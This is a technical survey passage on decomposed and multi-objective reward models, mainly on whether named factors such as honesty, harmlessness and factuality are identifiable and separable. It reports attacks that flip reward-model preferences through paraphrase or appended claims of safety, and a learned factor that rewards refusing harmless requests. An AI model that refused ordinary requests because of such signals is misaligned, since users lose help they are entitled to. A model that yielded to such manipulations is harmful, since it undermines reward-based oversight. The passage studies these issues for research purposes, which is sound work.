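| Answer B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 1.4 |

The original model weights harmlessness and honesty equally, while the alternative gives its harmlessness head zero weight. This difference matters when someone changes a weight. In the original model, doubling the weight on honesty gives A a score of 2.2 and B a score of 1.9, so A wins. If a developer using the alternative model mistakes its first head for honesty and doubles that head's weight, A scores 2.6 and B scores 2.8, so B wins.

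Letting the weights depend on the prompt, as ArmoRM's gate does, doesn't remove the problem. If the weights are g(x), the same matrix works for every prompt:

g(x)·c = (A⁻ᵀg(x))·(Ac).

ArmoRM also requires its weights to be non-negative and sum to 1, which rules out some mixtures but not all. For example, a model can replace harmlessness with "twice harmlessness minus honesty" and change the weights from (g₁, g₂) to (g₁ + g₂/2, g₂/2). On a risky prompt with weights (0.2, 0.8), answer A originally gets 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.5. After the change, the weights are (0.6, 0.4) and answer A's scores are (0.9, −0.1), which also give 0.5. The same argument applies to any mixture-of-experts reward model whose final reward is a weighted sum of scores.

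### What extra information would fix them

A more general form of this problem arises in research on disentanglement, which looks for representations whose components each respond to one underlying quality. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018), Locatello and colleagues proved that no method can find such a representation for arbitrary data from the observations alone. The theorem assumes that two or more statistically independent factors generate the data. Infinitely many other sets of factors could then generate the same observations. Locatello's thesis, *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021), explains that in these alternative sets, a change in one original factor changes every new factor. A representation that separates the factors of one set must therefore mix those of another, and no one can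 tell from the observations which set is real. According to *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), this remains true with infinite data.

Suppose honesty u and harmlessness v are independent and both follow a standard normal distribution. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives (u − v)/√2 and (u + v)/√2, which are also independent and standard normal, so we can't tell from their distribution that they are mixtures.

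Preference data contain slightly more information than raw observations, because the choices reveal something about the total reward. But one total per answer can't determine two or more parts. The theorem covers only independent factors, although *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) predicts a similar result for dependent ones. The matrix argument above applies to dependent factors too, which are common in real answers.

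The theorem concerns arbitrary data, and real data may have structure that favours the right solution. Four kinds of extra information could help:

- Labels are the most direct. If an annotator rates answer B's honesty at 0.5, a head that gives it 1.4 isn't measuring honesty.
- Sparsity means that only a few factors are active in each answer. Take one answer with scores (1, 0) and another with (0, 1). They have two non-zero scores between them, but after the mixing in the table they become (1, 0) and (1, 1), which have three. A method that prefers fewer non-zero scores will choose the original factors, provided that the data contain answers with one quality and not the other.
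- Non-negativity excludes factors such as "honesty minus harmlessness", which would be −0.4 for answer B. It doesn't exclude the mixture in the table, where every score and weight is zero or more.
- Varied environments can isolate a factor. If a second group of annotators gives harmlessness a weight of 2 and otherwise agrees with the first, subtracting the first group's reward from the second's leaves harmlessness. This works only if the developer knows that a single weight has changed.

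### Principal components

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, assume that the factors are perpendicular directions in the representation space. Their method, Decomposed Reward Models, starts with a frozen language model or reward model and 550,000 preference pairs, some labelled by people and some by GPT models. For each pair it computes the difference between the two answers' representations:

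z = h_chosen − h_rejected.

Principal component analysis then finds the perpendicular directions along which these differences vary most. These directions are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix Σ = E[zzᵀ], and each becomes a head. A model with 2 billion parameters yields 2,048 heads, and one with 8 billion yields 4,096. The method needs no further training and uses no preference loss.

Perpendicular directions are a poor match for qualities that tend to occur together. Suppose honesty and harmlessness lie on perpendicular axes, each with a variance of 1, and have a correlation of 0.5. The first principal component is then their sum and the second is their difference, both scaled to unit length, so neither component isolates honesty or harmlessness. If the correlation is zero, all directions have the same variance, and principal component analysis has no basis for choosing among them.

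The components also depend very little on what annotators chose, because swapping the chosen and rejected answers turns z into −z and leaves zzᵀ unchanged. The analysis therefore mostly finds how two answers to the same prompt tend to differ, whether or not anyone cares about the difference. Luo and colleagues derive an approximate link to preference learning, in which the best preference direction satisfies Σw = (2λ/c)w. Here λ is the strength of a penalty on large weights, and c comes from the approximation 1 − σ(u) ≈ 1/2 + cu. But c is −1/4, so the equation requires a negative eigenvalue, which no covariance matrix has.

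To interpret the heads, Luo and colleagues ran the 100 with the largest variance on labelled benchmark subsets and recorded which did best on each. Labels therefore come back in at the naming stage. These are results for a 2-billion-parameter reward model:

| Subset | One head trained on all preferences | Best of 100 components | Component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humour | 69.0% | 96.4% | 9 |
| User-friendliness | 50.6% | 79.8% | 9 and 26 |
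| Storytelling | 66.2% | 82.5% | 12 |
| Linguistic creativity | 81.7% | 88.5% | 12 |
| Safety | 75.9% | 74.5% | 0 and 8 |

Picking the best of 100 heads inflates these figures. The smaller subsets have just over 80 pairs, and if 100 heads guessed at random and each could be scored in either direction, the best would be correct on about 65% of pairs. The humour result is far above that, so component 9 does capture something. But it is also joint best on user-friendliness, so "humour" is too narrow a name for it. In the 8-billion-parameter model, component 0 was the best head for safety, chat, reasoning and scientific rigour, which suggests that it captures general quality rather than harmlessness.

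Luo and colleagues compared their components with random heads, combining 100 heads using weights fitted to a handful of pairs for each attribute. On the five attributes that include humour and storytelling, the smaller model's components averaged 90.0%, random heads 84.8% and the single trained head 71.4%, so most of the improvement came from having many directions to reweight. On safety, random heads did slightly better than the components in both reward models (80.0% against 78.3%, and 90.3% against 88.5%), although the components did better when a chat model supplied the representations. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't examine the heads individually and that their method doesn't control what each head means.

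### Sparse features

SARM, which Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, describe, relies on sparsity instead. The first stage uses ordinary web text and no preferences. A sparse autoencoder takes a language model's internal activation x at the last token of a text sequence, halfway through the layers, and rewrites it as a long list of features z:

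z = TopK(W_enc(x − b)), x̂ = W_dec z + b.

TopK keeps the largest entries and sets the rest to zero, and training minimises the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖². For a model with 4,096-entry activations, the paper's settings give 65,536 features, with at most 192 active at once. Training used 50 million text sequences.

In the second stage, the developers discard the layers above the autoencoder, freeze its encoder and add a head with one weight per feature:

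r = Σᵢ wᵢzᵢ.

They train this head and the remaining layers on about 80,000 preference pairs with the usual Bradley–Terry loss. To name the features, they run the finished model on a benchmark, collect the texts that activate each one and ask GPT-4o what the texts have in common.

Learning the features before seeing any preferences removes much of the freedom described above, since the preference data can no longer determine the mixture arbitrarily. But the layers below the encoder keep training, so the same feature can start responding to different texts. Leakage is therefore still possible, because the preference loss can push any useful information into whichever features already have weight. Naming the features after training avoids outdated names but doesn't prevent this leakage.

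Using sparse features didn't reduce overall accuracy. On RewardBench 2, the largest version of SARM scored 73.6, compared with 71.8 for an ordinary reward model from the Skywork series and 66.5 for ArmoRM. Replacing the pretrained encoder with a randomly initialised layer of the same size lowered SARM's score to 68.4, so the pretrained features help with ranking answers. Training the autoencoder on every token instead of final tokens lowered it to 71.5. On the benchmark's factuality questions, SARM scored slightly lower than the Skywork model, 68.5 compared with 69.7.

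### Non-negative factors

Non-negative factor analysis has long served to find topics in documents. A document can contain more or less of a topic but never a negative amount, so the topics have to add up to the whole instead of cancelling out. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, apply the idea to rewards:

r(x, y) = Σₖ θₖ(x, y) · Φₖ, with every θₖ ≥ 0 and Φₖ ≥ 0.

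There are 1,024 factors. The score θₖ measures how active factor k is in one answer, and Φₖ is its weight across the whole dataset. Both are probability distributions, which allows the model to represent uncertainty. The model learns them together with the underlying language model by minimising

L = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) + η · (KL_θ + KL_Φ).

The KL terms measure how far the learned distributions are from a prior chosen to encourage sparsity, and η is a small constant, 10⁻⁵ in most experiments.

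With 40,000 preference pairs and a 2-billion-parameter model, the factors raised accuracy on RewardBench from 64.5% to 72.5%. On a strong 8-billion-parameter reward model, accuracy rose only from 93.1% to 93.6%. The factors also made the smaller model less sensitive to length. Duan and colleagues tested this on the hard part of RM-Bench, where the rejected answers are deliberately longer and better formatted, and found that the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.488 to 0.123, even though length was never labelled as a problem.

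Duan and colleagues claim that non-negativity and sparsity guarantee a unique set of factors, apart from their order and scale. The theorem they cite requires some measurement that responds to only one factor. In topic modelling, a document provides thousands of word counts, so some word may well belong to a single topic. A reward model gives only one number per answer, the reward, which responds to a single factor only if that factor supplies the entire reward. Sparsity could even favour the wrong solution, since the weights (1, 0) on "honesty plus harmlessness" are sparser than (1, 1) on the separate qualities.

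They also checked stability by training four more versions, two with different random seeds, one with another base model and one with another dataset. They sorted the important factors into seven families, such as safety refusals, shallow answers and step-by-step instructions. The families are fairly stable, with four of the seven appearing in all five versions, but individual factors don't always fit a single family. In one version, factor 823 belongs to both "safety refusal" and its opposite, "unsafe direct compliance". In another, factor 146 covers shallow answers, step-by-step guidance and unsafe compliance.

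Factor 343 is one of the 20 with the largest weights, and Duan and colleagues list it under safety refusals. The answer that activates it most strongly is a model's refusal to help with the question "How do I blow up a balloon?" GPT-5, which wrote the factor descriptions, called it "Safety Misfire / Low-Quality Reply" and wrote that it responds both to refusals of harmless requests and to explicit harmful guidance.

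The factor's activation for the balloon refusal is 0.97 and its weight is 0.030, so it adds 0.029 to the reward. No factor in this model can lower the reward, so the benchmark's preferred answer can score higher only if other factors add more to it than to the refusal. A developer who raised the weight of factor 343 to make a chatbot safer would reward needless refusals, and perhaps harmful instructions too.

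### Separating causes from correlates

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces CausalRM, which aims only to divide the representation into two parts. One part should determine the reward, and the other should hold irrelevant properties, such as length or flattery. Earlier corrections, like ArmoRM's subtraction of verbosity, required someone to name the spurious feature first.

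An encoder turns h into two vectors, the causal part z_c and the non-causal part z_n, and three small networks use them:

1. A reward head predicts the reward from z_c alone.
2. A decoder reconstructs h from z_c and z_n together, so the encoder can't simply discard information.
3. An adversary tries to predict the annotators' choice from z_n. Training improves the adversary but reverses the sign of its gradient before it reaches the encoder, which pushes the encoder to remove anything the adversary can use.

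The full objective for the encoder is

L = L_pref + λ₁·KL_c + λ₂·‖h − ĥ‖² + λ₃·KL_n − λ₄·L_adv.

L_pref is the Bradley–Terry loss on the reward, L_adv is the same loss for the adversary, and ĥ is the reconstruction. The KL terms limit how much information each part can hold. Yang and colleagues trained the model on mathematical solutions and on conversations with an assistant, and they report rewards that are more accurate and less sensitive to length and flattery.

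The objective doesn't fully explain that result. A spurious feature is a problem because it predicts preferences in the training data. Suppose annotators pick the longer answer 60% of the time. An adversary given the lengths can reach a loss of 0.673, compared with 0.693 for guessing. Training therefore pushes the encoder to remove length from z_n. The decoder still needs length, so it tends to move into z_c, where the reward head can use it. The limit on information in z_c counteracts this and may explain why weak cues stay out. Preference data from a single setting can't show whether people chose an answer for its length or for something correlated with length. Data from varied settings could, as when the cube colours were reversed between robot tasks.

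CausalRM doesn't produce named factors either. Honesty, harmlessness and factuality would all belong in z_c, whose entries the reward head combines in a weighted sum. The matrix argument applies to those entries too.

### Features that detect a finished answer

Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) show in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* that a discovered feature can easily look more meaningful than it is. They selected 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward solutions that language models had written during reinforcement learning. They then trained a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features on Llama-3.1-8B's activations for these texts. They used the rewards only to choose the texts, not in the autoencoder's loss.

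Nagilla and colleagues used the silhouette score to measure how well the features separated good from bad reasoning. The score is near 0 for overlapping groups and near 1 for clearly separate ones. It was 0.005 for all the features together, and rose to 0.79 after they selected the features that individually distinguished the groups and projected them onto a map. On its own, the higher score might suggest that the autoencoder had found features for sound reasoning.

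Simple checks suggested that much of the apparent difference in reasoning was a difference in whether the model had finished. A classifier that used only word and phrase frequencies separated the groups with an AUC of 0.75 on held-out texts. Another used only the text's length, whether the reasoning section had an end marker, and whether there was a boxed final answer. It reached 0.70, though with a wide margin of error (±0.20). The model had boxed an answer in 99% of the high-reward solutions and 69% of the low-reward ones.

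Nagilla and colleagues also tried a general-purpose autoencoder that was not trained on the selected solutions. None of its features passed their selection threshold, and its 50 most discriminating features scored only 0.02. They conclude that the 0.79 mostly reflects fitting and selecting features on the same small dataset. Each result comes from a single run. The experiment also can't isolate the effect of filtering by reward, because it didn't include an autoencoder trained on unfiltered solutions of the same kind.

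The study concerns mathematical reasoning, but preference data carry the same risk. If annotators usually reject unfinished answers, a feature that detects a conclusion will predict their choices, and researchers might name it something like "factuality". Comparing each feature with length, formatting and word frequencies is an easy way to catch this mistake.

### Which qualities turned up

The principal components mainly captured style, including humour and storytelling, and the non-negative factors mainly captured format, brevity and refusal. SARM came closest to finding a harmlessness factor. The table below lists four of its features, with the names GPT-4o gave them and their weights in the reward.

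| Name | Weight (× 10⁻⁴) | Among the texts that activated it |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions and advice | −8.77 | Credit card theft; deleting evidence of hacking |
| Derogatory and offensive | −8.28 | A bar joke about nationalities; advice to use aliases |
| Ethical considerations | +7.06 | A warning about requests for sensitive information; an offer to answer more questions |
| Calculations and programming | +8.01 | A boxed numerical answer; advice on reusable code |

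The first feature is recognisably about harm, while the others are broader than their names or concern a topic. Zhang, Shi and colleagues also used labelled safety data to choose one feature and multiplied its weight by a constant. Rewards rose for the preferred answers to safety prompts and hardly changed for other answers, including the rejected answers to the same prompts. The feature therefore has a selective effect, but a refusal feature would produce the same result if many of the preferred answers are refusals.

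The closest result to a factuality factor comes from *SparseRM* (2025), which also builds a reward model from sparse features. On TruthfulQA, where the preferred answers are the true ones, four of its ten most prominent features concerned whether statements are correct. The ten include features that a public catalogue describes as "WRONG, untrue remarks" and "Negation or disagreement". Since TruthfulQA's questions invite misconceptions, its true answers often contradict something, and a feature for contradiction could do well there without detecting falsehood. The dataset's preference labels are also close to factuality labels, because they separate true answers from false ones.

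None of these methods is reported to find a factor recognisable as honesty. Ordinary preference data contain little information for separating honesty from factuality, because annotators can't see the policy's beliefs and so can't favour an honest mistake over a dishonest one. Sparsity can separate two qualities only if one appears without the other in the data, which is unlikely in these comparisons.

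## Do named factors measure what they say, and do they separate?

Researchers have begun to treat ArmoRM's 19 named scores as separate objectives. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) trained policies on mixtures of two scores at a time, drawn from qualities such as honesty, verbosity and safety, then evaluated the policies on five scores, three of which were not used in training. If ArmoRM's scores rise and fall together, those three were not really an independent test, because training on the other two would improve them as well.

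Several checks can show whether heads deserve their names and whether they separate.

| Check | Procedure | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Compare two heads' scores across many answers | Whether the heads confuse two qualities or the qualities really do occur together |
| Angle | Compute the cosine between two head vectors | How the scores behave on real answers |
| Probe | Train a classifier to recognise the quality from h | Whether the head uses that information |
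| Matched pairs | Score pairs of answers that differ in one quality | Whether the pairs differ in anything else |
| Added direction | Add a quality's direction to h and measure the change in reward | Whether the direction represents only that quality |

Matched pairs come closest to testing whether a factor measures the quality it is named for, provided that the test also includes pairs for other qualities. Suppose an honesty head picks the more honest answer in 90% of pairs that differ only in honesty. On pairs that are equally honest and differ only in factuality, it should pick the more factual answer about 50% of the time. If it picks that answer 85% of the time, it mostly measures something that honesty and factuality have in common.

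### Perpendicular heads with correlated scores

The correlation between two heads' scores depends on the head vectors and on how h varies from answer to answer. Write Σ for the covariance matrix of h across a set of answers. Then

corr(w₁·h, w₂·h) = w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ · w₂ᵀΣw₂).

The cosine of the angle between the heads is the same formula without Σ. The two numbers are guaranteed to be equal only if the entries of h are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

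Suppose h has two entries, one for honesty and one for factuality, each with variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. An honesty head (1, 0) and a factuality head (0, 1) are perpendicular, but their scores also have a correlation of 0.8. Each head measures exactly the property it is named for, and the scores are correlated because honesty and factuality are correlated in the answers.

Changing the factuality head to (−0.8, 1) would remove the correlation but make the head a poor measure of factuality. An answer with honesty 1 and factuality 1 would score 0.2, while an equally factual answer with honesty 0 would score 1. Developers therefore shouldn't expect uncorrelated scores for related qualities, but they do need the scores to differ on answers where the qualities differ.

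Perpendicular head vectors are also weak evidence of separation, because random vectors in high-dimensional spaces are usually nearly perpendicular. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, h has 4,096 dimensions, and two random directions in that space have a cosine between −0.03 and 0.03 about 95% of the time.

### Six concepts in two reward models

Nadaf (2026) applied the added-direction check to ArmoRM and a single-head Skywork model using *reward-lens*, a software library for inspecting reward models. For each of six concepts, the library takes pairs of answers that do and don't show the concept, averages the differences in h, and scales the result to length 1 to give a direction v. The alignment is the cosine between v and the reward direction w. The slope is the change in reward per unit of v added to h.

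| Concept | Skywork alignment | Skywork slope | ArmoRM alignment | ArmoRM slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.340 | 1.002 | 0.074 | 0.0034 |
| Verbosity | 0.323 | 0.911 | −0.052 | −0.0032 |
| Helpfulness | 0.290 | 0.847 | 0.080 | 0.0079 |
| Formality | 0.287 | 0.825 | 0.047 | 0.0040 |
| Confidence | 0.261 | 0.766 | 0.062 | 0.0063 |
| Hedging | 0.245 | 0.711 | 0.080 | 0.0063 |

Skywork's reward rose in nearly straight lines as Nadaf added more of each direction, which Nadaf takes as a strong sign that the model represents the concept as a linear direction. But by default the library adds the direction at the final layer, just before a linear head, and there

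r(h + αv) − r(h) = α(w·v) = α‖w‖ · alignment,

apart from the effect of a final normalisation step. Any direction added at that point would give roughly a straight line. The slope should also be a fixed multiple of the alignment, and in Skywork the ratio is between 2.8 and 2.9 for all six concepts. The causal test therefore adds almost nothing to the angle. Adding the direction at an earlier layer would be more informative, because the model would then have to process the change.

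The directions may not represent the concepts they are named after either. Confidence and hedging are close to opposites, so a reward that rises with one should fall with the other, but in both models it rises with both. The six directions probably share a component, such as fluency or general quality, that has little to do with any of the concepts. Nadaf also tested this more directly by giving Skywork hedged and authoritative versions of the same content. Skywork scored the authoritative versions lower, although its reward rises along the confidence direction. This is weak evidence because the test used only two pairs.

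Nadaf also computed cosines between the directions for helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity. They ranged from 0.534 to 0.917 in Skywork and from 0.341 to 0.954 in ArmoRM. A shared component of general quality would also explain these positive cosines, since an answer that people prefer for its safety is often better written too.

### What ArmoRM's small values show

Nadaf concludes that ArmoRM's reward doesn't align cleanly with any single concept. For this analysis, the library represents ArmoRM by the plain average of its 19 head vectors, without the prompt-dependent gating network. This average can hide a close match between a concept and one head. If the 19 vectors were perpendicular and equally long, a concept that coincided exactly with one of them would have a cosine of only 1/√19, or about 0.23, with the average. On a prompt where the gate gave that head nearly all the weight,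 the concept's cosine with the direction that actually sets the reward would be close to 1.

ArmoRM's slopes are about 1% of Skywork's, mostly because the two models use different reward scales. On pairs that test helpfulness, the two answers' rewards differ by an average of 6.4 points in Skywork and 0.08 in ArmoRM. Moving one unit along the helpfulness direction therefore changes the reward by about 13% of that average difference in Skywork and 10% in ArmoRM.

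The small alignments show that none of the six concepts dominates the average head. They don't test whether any individual head matches its name, and the six concepts don't include honesty, harmlessness or factuality. The library gives access to all 19 vectors, so a researcher could compare an honesty direction with the honesty head's vector and the other 18.

Nadaf mainly warns against using geometry to infer which components cause a reward. A reward is the sum of contributions from the model's components (the attention and MLP blocks in each layer), and the library calculates each contribution by projecting the component's output onto w. Nadaf compared these contributions with the effect of swapping a component's activations between the preferred and rejected answers. Across 64 components, the rank correlation between the two averaged −0.256 in Skywork and −0.027 in ArmoRM, using one pair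 of answers for each of three qualities.

For Skywork's helpfulness pair, the last layer's MLP block contributed 5.60 points, but swapping its activations had almost no effect. Nadaf attributes such gaps to redundancy, in which other components make up for the change. Redundancy can't explain the gap for the last block, because no later component could compensate. A likelier cause is that the procedure swaps activations only over the length that both texts share. The head uses only the final token, which keeps its original activation if the preferred answer is longer. The negative correlation may therefore result partly from the procedure.

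### When harmlessness means refusing

In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained 54 small reward models from the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families on HH-RLHF, a public dataset with separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. Some models learned only from the helpfulness comparisons, some only from the harmlessness ones, and some from both.

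Two sets of pairs from the XSTest test suite show what these models learned. The right choice is to refuse the request in one set and to answer it in the other. The table gives accuracy before and after Tanwar and Atanasova ablated selected neurons (set their activations to zero).

| Trained on | Should refuse, before → after | Should answer, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 98.7% → 71.2% | 5.8% → 32.8% |
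| Helpfulness | 11.5% → 27.5% | 91.4% → 70.1% |
| Both | 86.1% → 52.4% | 63.9% → 61.0% |

Before ablation, the harmlessness models preferred refusals almost regardless of the request. The "should answer" pairs show that these models mostly measured refusal, which the "should refuse" pairs alone could not distinguish from harmlessness. Only the models trained on both kinds of comparison did better than chance on both sets, although they often did worse than the more specialised model on its own kind of task.

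Tanwar and Atanasova averaged each neuron's activation over the text for one objective and selected the top 10%. Of the neurons selected in either the helpfulness or the harmlessness model, about 50% were selected in both, compared with 30% for random selections with the same number of neurons in each layer.

That comparison doesn't rule out overlap from neurons unrelated to either objective. Some neurons are probably very active on any text, and they would appear on both lists because all the models of a given size started from the same pretrained network. Repeating the selection on unrelated text would show how much of the overlap these neurons account for.

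Ablating the harmlessness neurons in the harmlessness models lowered accuracy on safety tasks by an average of 12 points and slightly raised it on helpfulness tasks. Ablating the helpfulness neurons in the helpfulness models lowered accuracy on helpfulness tasks by 7 points and raised it on safety tasks by about 5. Tanwar and Atanasova infer that each group of neurons supports its own objective and suppresses the other.

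However, the table suggests that ablation may just have pushed the models towards guessing. Almost any disruption will raise the accuracy of a model that is wrong 94% of the time. In the two specialised groups of models, accuracy rose on every safety task where it had been low and fell on every one where it had been high. Tanwar and Atanasova also found that the models' scores moved closer to zero after ablation, which fits this explanation.

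Next they tested the models trained on both objectives by ablating the shared and unshared neurons separately.

| Neurons ablated | Safety tasks | Helpfulness tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0% | 50.5% |
| Shared | −10.0 points | −4.4 points |
| Harmlessness only | −1.2 points | −0.8 points |
| Helpfulness only | 0.0 points | −0.8 points |

The shared neurons clearly matter more, and there are also more of them. If the two lists are equally long and overlap by 50% on this measure, the shared group is twice the size of either unshared group.

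Tanwar and Atanasova provide the best evidence of conflict. They copied the shared neurons' activations from a specialised model into a model trained on both objectives, then scored each task +1 if the helpfulness and harmlessness activations changed accuracy in the same direction and −1 if they changed it in opposite directions. On safety tasks, the average was −0.50 for the shared neurons and +0.38 for random ones. On helpfulness tasks, it was close to zero for both (−0.04 and +0.09). The same neurons therefore seem to carry opposing signals, at least on safety tasks. If a developer puts a helpfulness head and a harmlessness head on one h, the layers below may not keep the two apart.

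### How strongly a quality affects the score

Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, estimate how much a reward changes with each quality of a text. They used GPT-4 Turbo to label the texts in HH-RLHF's 160,800 pairs for 19 yes-or-no features, including harmlessness, helpfulness and eloquence. They then fitted the regression

r = α + Σ β_τ · (1 if the text has feature τ, otherwise 0) + error,

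where α is a separate constant for each pair, so that differences between prompts don't affect the result. They call the coefficient β_τ the feature imprint. It estimates how many more points a text receives if it has the feature, with the other labelled features held constant.

Revel and colleagues compared two versions of a 435-million-parameter reward model, one trained without HH-RLHF and one trained with it. With HH-RLHF, the imprint of harmlessness rose from −0.85 to 2.09 and that of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81, as intended. But an imprint is a correlation, so if harmless answers in the data tend to have some unlabelled property, such as a stock phrase, the coefficient for harmlessness will include its effect.

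They also measured alignment resistance, their term for the share of pairs in which the reward model prefers the answer the annotator rejected. The share was 43% without training on HH-RLHF and 26% with it. This training corrected the ranking in 26% of pairs but reversed a correct ranking in 8%.

The data, and not only the model, is probably partly at fault. GPT-4 Turbo rated 73% of the pairs as showing no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness. Where it had a preference, its choice matched the annotators' on 86% of the pairs that the reward model had ranked correctly all along, but on only 34% of those the reward model had ranked wrongly both times. A disagreement rate of 26% isn't unusual, since InstructGPT's annotators disagreed with one another about as often.

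### The same answer in different words

A factor that measures honesty should score two answers about equally if they make the same claims in different words. Revel and colleagues tried a mild version of this test on the whole reward. They had a language model rewrite 1% of the pairs in a different style while keeping the meaning, and the reward model's agreement with annotators fell from 74% to 71%. Tone was the only feature with a clear effect. The odds that the reward model would switch to the wrong answer rose by 13% if the rewriting made the preferred answer less positive, and by 12% if it made the rejected answer more positive.

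*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) searches for the worst case instead. The method works on pairs that the reward model ranks correctly:

1. It calculates which words in each answer have the greatest influence on the reward, using the reward's gradient.
2. GPT-4o replaces those words with others that keep the meaning.
3. The method repeats both steps until the reward model prefers the wrong answer.

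In one example, the better answer advises someone who drinks to relieve stress to try deep breathing or mindfulness, while the worse answer expresses pleasure that they enjoy drinking. Rewording both answers keeps most of their meaning, but the reward model then scores the worse one higher. The researchers flipped rankings this way in four reward models, including one trained for safety. They analysed only the pairs they flipped, so the results don't show how often paraphrasing flips a ranking.

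A simpler attack adds a sentence to each answer, warning that the better one may be harmful or misleading and stating that the worse one is helpful and safe. This also reversed the models' preferences. It tests wording less cleanly, because a reader might reasonably trust an answer less if it comes with a warning. But it is a useful check for a harmlessness head, which should respond to an answer's content rather than its claims about itself.

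The flipped pairs can be detected from the model's internal features, but correcting them was harder. A classifier using a Skywork model's raw activations could barely distinguish paraphrased safety pairs from the originals (50.9% accuracy), while one using sparse-autoencoder features was 94.6% accurate. A learned correction based on the same features restored the right ranking in 81.3% of the pairs with added sentences but only 20.5% of the paraphrased pairs.

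### When one rating colours another

Even perfectly trained heads can only be as distinct as their labels. Psychologists have known since 1920 that people's overall impressions influence their ratings of individual attributes (the halo effect). If annotators rate answers they like as more honest, an honesty head will learn to measure how much annotators like an answer.

Ratings in public datasets overlap heavily. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), the correlation between helpfulness and correctness is 0.943, up from 0.853 in the earlier HelpSteer. Helpfulness correlates less with coherence (0.498) and very little with verbosity (0.060). *HelpSteer* (2023) reports that correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity together explain 73.0% of the variation in helpfulness. Correctness alone explains about 72.7%, given its correlation of 0.853 with helpfulness, so the other three add almost nothing.

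Wrong answers are usually unhelpful, so these correlations aren't necessarily mistakes. *HelpSteer2* suggests that correctness matters more in the newer data because nearly all the answers are coherent. But annotators' consistency can help detect shared errors. *Poolwise* (2026) puts the reliability of a single HelpSteer2 annotator at 0.62 for helpfulness and 0.63 for correctness, where 1 is perfect. Averaging three such annotators would raise both figures to about 0.83. If errors in the two ratings were unrelated, the correlation between the averages could be at most 0.83. Reaching 0.943 would take about ten annotators per answer.

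Unless HelpSteer2 used that many, annotators who overrated an answer's correctness must have tended to overrate its helpfulness too. A halo effect would produce this pattern. An ordinary misunderstanding would also produce it, because an annotator who wrongly thinks a claim is false will mark the answer down on both correctness and helpfulness.

When two sets of ratings are highly correlated, a head's accuracy on one of them can't confirm that it measures the quality it is named for. The helpfulness and correctness ratings have a correlation of 0.943, so a head labelled "correctness" that perfectly reproduced the helpfulness ratings would have that same correlation with the correctness ratings. Pairs of responses that differ in correctness but not in helpfulness could reveal the mismatch, but there are few such pairs when the ratings are this similar.

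Some ratings depend more on the question than on the answer. According to *Poolwise*, differences between prompts account for 64% of the variation in HelpSteer2's complexity ratings but only 2% of the variation in its helpfulness ratings. A complexity head could therefore predict its labels fairly well by recognising difficult questions.

UltraFeedback's ratings raise the same concern for honesty and truthfulness. *Few-shot Steerable Alignment* (2024) trained reward models on preferences derived from the dataset's helpfulness, honesty or truthfulness ratings. Honesty and truthfulness separated less clearly than the other combinations, and the researchers suspect this is because the two have similar meanings. Another possible cause is that GPT-4 rated honesty without access to the answering models' beliefs.

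Asking a judge model about several qualities at once can make the overlap worse. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) finds that a judge's verdict on one criterion can depend on which other criteria are in the same request, even when the answer is identical. To avoid this, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) has its judges assess one criterion at a time in its main experiments. This removes the interference, but the judge still sees the whole answer, so a halo effect remains possible, as GPT-3.5's low factuality score for "Robots" suggests.

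A researcher can measure the halo effect directly by varying one quality and asking about another. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) asks a model to rate one attribute of an item, then asks again after describing an unrelated attribute as good or bad. If the rating shifts, there is a halo effect. A similar test for honesty labels could keep an answer's claims fixed, make its tone warmer or colder, and check whether the honesty rating changes.

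## Combining, reweighting and removing factors

Reinforcement learning needs one number per answer, so a developer with separate scores for honesty, harmlessness and factuality must combine them before training a policy. The rule for combining them can change which answer gets the highest reward, even when the separate scores stay the same. A developer who finds that answers earn reward for something they shouldn't, such as formatting, can subtract that quality's contribution from the reward or edit the trained reward model.

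### Five rules and one pair of answers

Write r_k for an answer's score on factor k and w_k for that factor's weight. The usual rules are:

- Weighted sum: R = Σ w_k·r_k.
- Prompt-dependent weights: R = Σ g_k(x)·r_k, where the weights change with the prompt x, as in ArmoRM's gating network.
- Product: R = Π r_k^(w_k).
- Hard gate: R = r_fact if r_harm ≥ t, and a very low value otherwise.
- Constraint with a multiplier: maximise the average of r_fact while keeping the average of r_harm at or above t. Training uses R = r_fact + μ(r_harm − t), raising μ while the average is too low and lowering it while the average is high enough.

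Suppose answer A has factuality 0.9 and harmlessness 0.2, and answer B has 0.5 on both.

| Rule | A | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, equal weights | 1.1 | 1.0 | A |
| Prompt-dependent, 0.8 on factuality and 0.2 on harmlessness | 0.76 | 0.50 | A |
| Prompt-dependent, 0.2 on factuality and 0.8 on harmlessness | 0.34 | 0.50 | B |
| Product | 0.18 | 0.25 | B |
| Gate at harmlessness 0.4 | Fails | 0.50 | B |
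| Multiplier μ = 1, t = 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.60 | A |
| Multiplier μ = 2, t = 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.70 | B |

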